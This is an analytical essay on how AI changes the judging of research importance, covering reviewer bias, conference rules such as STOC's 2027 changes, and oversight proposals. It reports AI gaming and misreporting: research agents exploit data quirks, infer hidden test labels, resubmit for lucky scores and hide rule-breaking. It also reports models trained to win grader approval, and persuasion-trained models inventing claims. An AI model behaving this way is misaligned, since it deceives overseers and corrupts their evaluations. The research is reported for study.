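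Peng and colleagues lean towards the explanation that better proposals contain more promotional words, because proposals with more of these words also combined earlier work in more unusual ways, and the funded ones led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. But this measure of novelty did not predict funding, so novelty can't explain much of the link between promotional words and funding. The journal result is also ambiguous, because applicants who promote their proposals well may promote their papers well too.

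To isolate the effect of the promotional words, the researchers replaced them with neutral synonyms. No human reviewer saw the altered proposals. A language model judged them, and only on how positive their tone was. The scores fell, unsurprisingly, because promotional words are positive almost by definition. Whatever its cause, the correlation would be a poor guide to an agent's work, because people may promote their better ideas more, whereas an agent can add promotional language to anything.

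*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on author prestige in which researchers were asked to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. The reviewers saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's name, or no name. Among those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% who saw no name and 65% who saw the associate's. The effect is very large, but the experiment used only one paper, and a recommendation to reject reflects more than the paper's importance.

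Some reliance on reputation makes sense when a reviewer can't check every step, since a careful author's work is more likely to be right. That reason no longer applies when a machine has checked the proof. Overseers could hide which company or model produced a piece of work, but this may not be enough, because reviewers in the IdeaTaste trial usually recognised machine-written proposals without being told.

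Technical content that adds nothing can also impress people. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed two research abstracts to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. One abstract included an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context, and participants tended to rate that research more highly. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show the effect. So expertise seems to help, but judging importance often means comparing work from different fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them.

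### Training a model for approval

Studies of presentation test changes that somebody chose, but training can find changes that nobody thought of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers and people as the final judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training for predicted human approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

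Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

This kind of change makes a judge's approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges accept 80% of the right ones. If they also accept 41% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 66% chance of being right. If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 55%, barely above the 50% chance for an answer picked at random.

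A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. It found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained saw only a short extract, too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When the replicators fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored both problems but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall.

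Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The original team also argued that the limited information was realistic because human judges often can't read everything. Even so, the replication makes the 2024 result weak evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead.

The flawed set-up may be more relevant to judgments of importance. Training for approval improves correctness when the judge has the passage and can reward correct answers, but a judge of importance usually has no equivalent, because the consequences of the research haven't happened yet. Such a judge can see how convincing the case for the research is, and training can improve that case without improving the research. This is an inference, since neither team tested anything like a research proposal.

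Asking judges to be more sceptical may not solve the problem. If they have no way to check claims, their scepticism may push a model to make stronger claims rather than more accurate ones. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned rewards only for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, training raised the average change in belief from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims also rose, in one test from about one per conversation to more than six. Models trained on a stubborn listener used false information almost every time, compared with 73% of the time for those trained on a neutral one.

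### Research agents working towards a score

Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents did real research and were scored automatically, with no human judge. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), the agents worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would reach with perfect labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with perfect labels, a method that gets it to 70% scores 0.5.

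Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs and worked out some hidden test labels from the scores they got back. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents kept finding new ones after the researchers added safeguards.

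The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data, so its score of 0.97 probably isn't due to tricks alone. But when the team tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training infrastructure, the improvement was only half a point, within the range of noise. The researchers suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal from the model, and they note that the agents' ideas often depend on features of the data and models they started with.

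Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August 2026 with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The scoring was again automatic, though language models did some of the grading. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for ideas from experienced human researchers. That comparison favours the agents because they made over 150 attempts in one run, while the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic reports a much smaller lead, about 20%, over the best human proposal.

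A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those records. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. Even a low rate matters when only the best result counts, because 2.4% of the roughly 160 records for each kind of misbehaviour is about four, and a single successful cheat could take first place. The true rate may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

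Agents might not exploit a human judge of importance as much, because several of the tricks relied on exact, immediate and almost unlimited feedback. A human panel's scores are few, slow and very noisy, and its members can object to something odd that no rule covers. Much of this protection disappears if developers train a reward model on the panel's judgments, because an agent can then consult a fast and consistent copy of the panel as often as training allows.

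Cheating is harder to detect when a judge scores importance than when a benchmark scores performance. The researchers could recognise cheating on the benchmark because the agents had clear rules to break, and they could test a suspicious method on fresh data. No rule cleanly separates a persuasive introduction from an exaggerated one, and evidence of whether a paper was important may take decades to arrive.

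The two projects also raise the question of whether agents need human taste at all. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. Wen and Qiu's team suggest that, if taste means picking directions that turn out well, agents may need only a diverse set of directions to try. But in the April experiment, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress, and in August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used a single published technique. People chose the problems and benchmarks in both projects, so the results concern taste in methods for a fixed goal and leave open whether agents can choose goals well.

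### Agents that aim at the grader

An agent can score highly because it pursues what its developers want, or because it pursues whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the graders were automated.

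The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

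An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, but their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

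Højmark and colleagues didn't test human graders. Safety training might reduce the effect, but they warn that it might only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. If an agent trained on a panel's judgments of importance developed the same tendency, it would choose work it expected the panel to like. Its choices would look excellent as long as the panel was right. If the panel had a known bias, such as a preference for fashionable topics, the agent would follow that bias even if it could tell that another project mattered more.

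### Changing the judge's mind

An agent could also try to change the judge's opinions instead of adapting to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The judges were 6,923 people recruited online. In the main experiments, they rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, prepared in advance and moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

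AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner had made many inaccurate claims. This is worrying for judgments of importance, because a proof assistant that can certify a theorem can't check a long list of reasons why the theorem matters.

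In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Letting reviewers question an agent may help them understand its work, but it also gives the agent a more effective way to persuade them.

AI's persuasiveness matters because it can lead people to wrong answers as well as right ones. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this by having people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers had less influence in both directions. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest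 in their choice, so disclosing an agent's incentives may not protect a judge.

The effects of persuasion fade, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, there was also no detectable effect on new donations. This fading is good for a research field's long-term opinion, but it does little to protect a training signal, because a reviewer's score affects the agent immediately, long before the reviewer might reconsider.

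These experiments concerned policy opinions, donations and investments, and the judges were mostly members of the public. Experts may be harder to persuade about their own subject. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But knowing more about a public policy than other survey participants falls far short of expertise.

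None of these studies asked experts to rate the importance of a piece of research before and after an AI system argued for it. The nearest evidence comes from the reproduced NIH panels, where discussion among human experts produced agreement within each panel but not between panels. This suggests that argument can change experts' opinions of a proposal a lot, and in different directions depending on who is on the panel. An AI system in the same discussion might have as much influence as a persuasive colleague, or considerably more, but this is an untested guess.

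## What happened in mathematics and computer science when checked results became cheap

Each of those experiments changed one thing and kept the rest fixed. In 2026, by contrast, AI made correct results much easier to produce across mathematics and computer science at about the same time, so no unaffected field could serve as a control group. The year is still informative because conferences, hiring committees and individual mathematicians had to say openly what they would reward once correct proofs were plentiful.

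### How fast submissions grew

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's explanation of its new rules also gives figures for two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, and for the machine learning conference ICLR.

| Conference | Editions compared | Growth in submissions |
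|---|---|---|
| STOC | 2026 to 2027 | 108% (about 800 to 1,665) |
| SODA | 2026 to 2027 | 50% |
| ITCS | 2026 to 2027 | 66% |
| ICLR | 2026 to 2027 | 200% (20,000 to 60,000) |

AI is only one cause of this growth. Submissions to ICLR had already grown from 12,000 to 20,000 the year before. The organisers write that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research. If submissions had grown by two thirds again, ICLR would have received about 33,000 papers, so the latest jump is far above the earlier trend. But newcomers, resubmissions and pressure to publish could explain some of the excess. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that young theorists were publishing more and smaller papers before AI could help them, because departments counted papers.

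Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, and that rejected papers count towards the limit.

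Submissions then reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years, so the limit had no obvious effect on the total. One month isn't enough to judge, however, since October's total might have been even higher without the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that co-authors could easily get round the rule by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

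Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The limit also makes authors partly responsible for judging importance, because someone with six finished papers has to pick two. They know their own work well, but they have a reason to pick the papers that others will like.

Monthly submissions in combinatorics have almost doubled since 2025, but the totals don't show how good the extra papers are. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, doesn't know whether the increase comes from poor papers or from researchers solving real problems faster, but expects poor papers to be at least part of the cause. The difference matters to anyone judging importance, because poor papers give reviewers more to reject, while more good papers make it harder to choose between them.

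### The load on reviewers

Suppose every STOC paper gets three reviews, and the 99 members of the programme committee share them equally before outside reviewers take any. Each member would write about 24 reviews if there were 800 papers, and about 50 if there were 1,665. According to STOC's call for papers, submissions are due by 2 November 2026 and decisions by 1 February 2027, so 50 reviews would mean nearly four a week for 13 weeks.

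The load may turn out lighter, because the list of 1,665 papers was made before 16 November, the deadline after which STOC treats papers without an uploaded video as withdrawn. But if members wrote only 24 reviews each, as before, 1,665 papers would get an average of 1.4 reviews. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment implies that one review has a reliability of 0.26. At that figure, the reliability of a paper's average score would fall from 0.51 with three reviews to about 0.33 with 1.4.

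If STOC accepts about as many papers as before, its acceptance rate will also halve. The NeurIPS committees agreed less on which papers to accept when the list was shorter. AI can help check proofs, but committee members still have to compare twice as many papers and decide which ones matter.

### Five new rules at STOC

STOC's committee voted to adopt its new rules and calls them experiments. It worries mainly that AI lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems, the area or the reasons for studying them.

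| Rule for 2027 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five papers | Keep the total low enough for the committee to discuss papers properly |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Make authors stand behind their work, and make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
| All submissions are public | Discourage unfinished drafts, and let reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality |
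| An author explains the paper in a video | Check that the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Everyone may use AI and should disclose it | Help authors with research and writing, and help reviewers check proofs and earlier work |

These rules make authors accountable and test whether they understand their papers, but do little to distinguish important papers from unimportant ones. An author could give a flawless talk on why n² + n + 7,412 is always even, while a paper presenting Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might fail the video test because nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. That would be fair on the understanding view, but on the consequence view the rule would exclude one of the most important theorems ever proved.

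STOC requires authors to discuss their paper's importance within the first twelve pages, and the video should also cover why the results are interesting. But the committee still has to judge those arguments much as it did before, and AI can help authors make them more persuasive. The committee expects its members to use AI to support their own judgment, not to replace it. It lists checking correctness, finding earlier work and understanding technical points as uses for reviewers, but doesn't list judging importance.

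Showing reviewers the authors' names may bias them. In the experiment with the finance paper, reviewers were far kinder when they saw a Nobel laureate's name. ICLR avoids this risk and keeps much of the accountability by hiding the names during review and publishing them afterwards, even for rejected papers.

STOC's rules also have to be compatible with those of other institutions. The original call for papers required authors to post every submission on arXiv. Under arXiv's new limit, someone who wrote five papers alone could have posted only two of them in October. In the later version of the rules, STOC's organisers post the papers themselves.

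### Rejecting a paper because of its talk

STOC states that "the main artifact being evaluated is still the paper, not the video", but its video instructions to authors allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, "with no consideration of the technical merits". One way to reconcile the two is to treat the talk as a minimum requirement and rank the papers that meet it on their written content. That would fit the committee's worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions.

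But reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Each video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so a member with 50 papers would need 17 to 25 hours to watch them all. Suppose each of a paper's three reviewers has an even chance of watching, independently of the others. There is then a one in eight chance that nobody sees a given talk. Two papers with equally poor talks could therefore get different decisions depending on whether anyone watched. Requiring at least one reviewer to watch each talk would reduce this inconsistency.

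A recorded talk is also a limited test of understanding. An author must appear and speak in it, but AI may help prepare the slides and organise the presentation, and production quality doesn't count. Someone could rehearse an explanation without being able to answer a question about it. But the rule still achieves its purpose if preparing the video leads an author to learn what the proof does.

STOC's decisions are not due until February 2027, so nobody can yet tell how often reviewers will use this power. Even then, it will be difficult to tell what effect each rule had, because all five started together and the pool of papers changed at the same time.

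### Limits, tracks and hiring

ICLR set much looser limits for 2027. Each person may be an author of at most 20 papers and may submit only one paper on which no author is a qualified reviewer. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit this high to protect junior researchers, who don't control which papers a senior colleague joins. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, so the limit mainly affects extreme cases.

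The one-paper rule is likely to affect more people. In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had an author on the committee. The rule therefore uses an author's experience as a rough predictor of quality, though the organisers acknowledge that many papers with no author on the committee were excellent. They also warn that the rule gives qualified reviewers an incentive to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

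ICLR's organisers call correctness "mostly objective" and significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a community's collective taste. In the same post, they say that current AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions. If significance is entirely subjective, that can only mean that the systems' taste differs from the community's. The organisers probably mean the stronger claim that AI systems pick questions that lead nowhere, but in that case significance is at least partly objective.

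Another option is to compare papers only with others in which AI played a similar role. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, divides papers into four classes by AI's role: none, a minor role that would earn a person an acknowledgement, a role that would earn a person co-authorship, and the leading role. A conference would put these classes into separate tracks, perhaps merging some, and accept the best papers in each track. Authors in the last class would declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions.

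Tracks like these would help preserve a community of people who can do mathematics themselves, one of Feige's stated aims. They would be less useful for judging results, because the same theorem could be accepted in one track and rejected in another, although its implications would be the same. Someone would also have to decide how many places each track gets, which would largely determine how much the conference values each kind of work. Authors might slant their declarations to enter an easier track. Fortnow similarly expects people to word AI disclosures in general carefully once committees use them to judge candidates.

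Recommendation letters may not be a good substitute, because many now seem to be AI-generated too. Fortnow therefore recommends a hiring statement from a group of theory faculty. It advises departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. A live talk is a better test than a video because the audience can interrupt.

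The limit of three papers gives candidates no reason to produce a fourth just to raise their count, and it leaves committees more time to read. It still relies on candidates to pick their most important work and on committees to recognise it. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each applicant for a single paper, but it was unclear whether someone read every paper.

### How mathematicians received OpenAI's October release

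In mathematics, the largest test of opinion came on 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they covered 372 of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

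The most celebrated result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form says that none of the zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the central line. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". In that remark, he treats the theorem's importance as beyond doubt and leaves open only who, if anyone, deserves the credit.

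Leech and colleagues called this result's significance unprecedented if the proof was right, but saw no practical use for it. On its originality, they quoted one commentator's verdict of "nothing much". Any single score would depend on how a judge weighted significance, usefulness and originality, and it would soon have been out of date. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days later and made the weaker statement about the same zeros redundant, though OpenAI's paper also covers a wider family of functions. Mathematicians who now rate the October theorem lower are responding to Alpöge's proof and have not changed their values.

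Reactions to the release as a whole were mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' collection *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu wrote that almost all the major open problems of group theory were on OpenAI's list. Wu also noticed that some people were calling the solved problems in their own fields "not so important". They may have been right about particular problems, or they may have been consoling themselves. What they wrote about those problems before October would help to show which. Henry Wilton, by contrast, named problems on the list that matter a great deal to people in the field, and argued that open problems have the value mathematicians have given them.

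In his response, Roman Sauer described a favourite technique from one area of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. Both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. This resembles Shor's test of whether a theorem proves useful in another area. Machine proofs may therefore show the importance of earlier human work much sooner than the decades it used to take. This inference needs a little caution, since a model may use a technique because it has encountered it before and not because the problem requires it.

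These responses came from people who chose to write within days of the release, so they don't show how common each opinion was. Institutions and volunteers soon responded too. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work and accused OpenAI of disregarding the norms of research. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which can be hard to understand and can lack citations. People are unlikely to rewrite proofs they think are worthless, so the project suggests that many of the results matter to them. It also shows that a correct proof can still need a lot of work.

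### Whether the field always rewarded being first

Some mathematicians regard the AI companies as outsiders who don't share the field's values. Abbes and Miller (2026), in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, compare the arrival of AI-generated proofs to an occupation by a foreign power. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, disagrees completely and argues that the companies are following the field's own rules. According to Zibrowius, mathematicians have always most valued being the first to prove a theorem, which can lead to a job. Explaining someone else's proof earns only a compliment, and hardly anyone wins a grant by promising a clearer proof of a known result.

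Zibrowius also describes an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had produced. Anyone who asked the model the same question would have got the same answer, so the paper had to come out at once.

Harlev solved an open problem in queueing theory with AI and spent three weeks refining the proof until the main idea was clear. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. Harlev describes the situation researchers face as a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing lets a researcher beat rivals who take time to polish their proofs and avoid losing the credit to rivals who rush, so everyone rushes, even if they would all prefer a field in which people took more care. Harlev's account is anecdotal, but it agrees with what others report.

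Zibrowius reads too much into the Leiden declaration, a widely endorsed statement of mathematicians' values. The declaration says that specific authors should take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness, which Zibrowius takes to mean that only being first matters. But taking responsibility for a proof is different from being first to prove a result, and it is close to what STOC now demands of its authors.

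### What a proof is worth when machines can supply it

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, doubts that mathematics needs AI-generated proofs to multiply so quickly. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), he accepts that problems with urgent applications will benefit. His doubts concern problems like a famous conjecture in percolation theory, the study of how random connections join up into large networks. Above a critical density of connections, an infinite network forms, and the conjecture is that none exists exactly at that density.

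Duminil-Copin tried to prove this for years and failed, but he considers the effort a success. Through it he began working with Vincent Tassion, who was attempting the same simplified version, and with Michael Aizenman and Vladas Sidoravicius on a related model. He, Aizenman and Sidoravicius proved the conjecture for that model and revived a technique from the 1980s that mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. The failed attempts also produced dozens of ideas that were useful elsewhere.

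On this account, an open problem can be more valuable than its solution, and an agent that quickly proves the conjecture might remove most of that value. An agent trained only on how important people say a problem is would never learn to distinguish the value of working on the problem from the value of solving it. But Duminil-Copin's attempts turned out unusually well, and other people spend years on a problem and get little from it. A machine proof might also contain ideas as useful as those human attempts would have produced, if someone can extract them.

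In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that judges assign credit for a paper after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might include the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from writing style. Suppose a paper contains a new definition, a ten-page proof and a numerical check. If current tools can produce the proof and the check once they have the definition, the author gets credit for the definition and the choice of problem.

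This would give definitions the credit that Bessis complained they lack. But the baseline moves whenever the tools improve, so a proof that earned credit in January might earn none by December. The rule also can't be used to judge research agents, because anything a standard tool produced would score zero, however much followed from it. Guo intends it to measure human contribution, which is different from importance.

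### Changed values or changed rewards

The changes in 2026 were mostly in how much credit people get for a result. The hiring statement treats a paper from June 2026 differently from one written in July, and Guo would give a proof less credit because a machine could have produced it. Neither implies that the theorem itself matters less, just as only the price of gold falls in Braverman's analogy.

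People have long valued many of the qualities they now want to reward. Thurston was defending human understanding in the 1990s. Zibrowius recalls a young mathematician at a panel in 2012 asking how the field could come to value those who present mathematics as much as those who create it, as music does with performers and composers. Fortnow wonders why it took AI for theorists to put quality over quantity. The field may be bringing its rewards closer to values its members already held, though Zibrowius would say they never held them very strongly.

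So far these are mostly proposals. Feige's tracks and Guo's rule are suggestions by individuals, and the hiring statement is only advice. Harlev wants each journal, conference and department to announce its own new priorities immediately, without waiting for the field to agree. If they do, standards will differ between institutions and keep changing for some time. That is a reasonable way for people to adapt, but it would make it harder to train an agent on their decisions.

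An agent trained on hiring and publication records up to mid-2026 would have learned to value being first with a proof, just as some of the people who make those decisions were giving it less weight. Opinions about which old problems matter seem to have been more stable. Hardly anyone thought the Riemann hypothesis was a less important question after a machine had answered it. But AI is quickly solving the famous problems whose importance mathematicians had long agreed on, and overseers will have no such history of agreement to consult for the questions that replace them.

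## Methods proposed for overseeing judgments of importance

Misjudging which research matters is most dangerous in AI safety. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan for agents to do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

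### Why honest agents could still mislead

Besides the mistakes that survive training for approval, agents make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for these. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to go wrong in the same places. For example, ten papers might each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Agents can also produce so much research that these shared assumptions become hard to trace, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

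Bowkis and colleagues classify steering a body of research as a task that is hard to supervise. It involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Someone who approves papers one at a time could make the right decision on each paper and still not notice that all the papers depend on the same assumption.

In most fields, later work corrects errors of judgment, as it did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit this process with much of scientific progress, though they think it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. They don't think AI safety can rely on it, because an error may be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

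In mathematics, a misjudged priority mostly wastes time. If a panel overrates a dull theorem, other people will ignore the theorem. Proof assistants also remove much of the worry about whether arguments nobody can follow are correct. But later work is much less likely to reveal that a panel underrated a good theorem, because a theorem nobody reads has little chance to prove useful. The concerns about volume and shared mistakes also apply, since an agent with a blind spot will have it in everything it writes. The argument is therefore less urgent outside AI safety, but much of it still holds.

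Suppose an agent submits 100 theorems, all certified by Lean, and a panel of mathematicians has time to read ten. If the panel picks ten at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the best one. If something else picks the ten, that choice may matter more than the panel's judgment of them.

### Training on easier judgments

One way to pick out important results is to train a model on judgments of importance that people can check and hope that it does well on those they can't. The model might learn from old theorems whose later use is known, then rank 100 new ones so that a panel can read the top ten.

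Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can score. They suggest practising on tasks where someone knows the answer, such as questions that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, or research projects that finished after the model's training data ends.

Some evidence suggests that skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to tasks that can't be checked. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had language models judge arguments about subjects such as ethics and decision theory. Extended reasoning made little difference, lowering Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raising Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to questions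 without checkable answers. Those models are now old, and the guess may not hold for newer ones.

A trained ranker would improve reliability because it can apply one standard to all 100 theorems. Its validity would depend on whether machine-made theorems resemble the human-made ones it was trained on. In the trial with competition problems, models were much worse at predicting people's interest in machine-written problems than in human-written ones. An agent trained against the ranker could also learn to exploit it, as it could any other reward model.

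### Breaking importance into checkable claims

Overseers could instead require the agent to support each theorem with specific claims about its consequences. It might claim that a theorem settles a special case of a known conjecture, shortens several proofs in Mathlib, or removes an assumption from twelve published results. Lean could check the first two claims, and a specialist could check the third. The panel would then read the ten theorems with the strongest verified claims, which would exclude trivial results such as the theorem that n² + n + 7,412 is always even.

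Someone still has to judge how much the special case matters. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this is true an open question.

Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose a theorem has ten possible applications, each with a 20% chance of working out. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they all depend on the same unproved assumption, that chance may be only 20%. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain claims that depend on each other.

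On the consequence view, checkable claims would improve validity. They would also make the judgment harder to game, because an agent can't use persuasion to make a failed proof pass. But the agent could still produce many small, easily checked consequences that nobody needs. New definitions would do badly under this method, since their consequences often take years to appear.

### How much of a preference people can put into words

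Checkable claims and written scoring guides both require people to say what they value. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this is possible in 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes or which jokes get the most votes. For each task, it compared simple programs, written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices.

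They measured the written criteria's improvement over chance as a share of the best trained model's improvement. For example, if chance is 50%, the trained model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the written criteria rank 65% correctly, the share is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. More criteria, better wording and stronger language models did not close the gap.

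Automatic checks alone did much worse on some tasks, with a share as low as 13%. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, correctness checks barely helped predict which answers the asker would accept. These programs examined the text of an answer and not its consequences, so their results are only a rough guide to how well checkable claims would work.

The gap affects which work gets picked. When the written criteria and the trained model disagreed about which paper in a group was highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. But what people can't put into words may be bias rather than good taste. Spangher and colleagues controlled for dozens of irrelevant cues, including topic, venue and year, but the trained model could still have learned a bias that reviewers share and would be embarrassed to write down.

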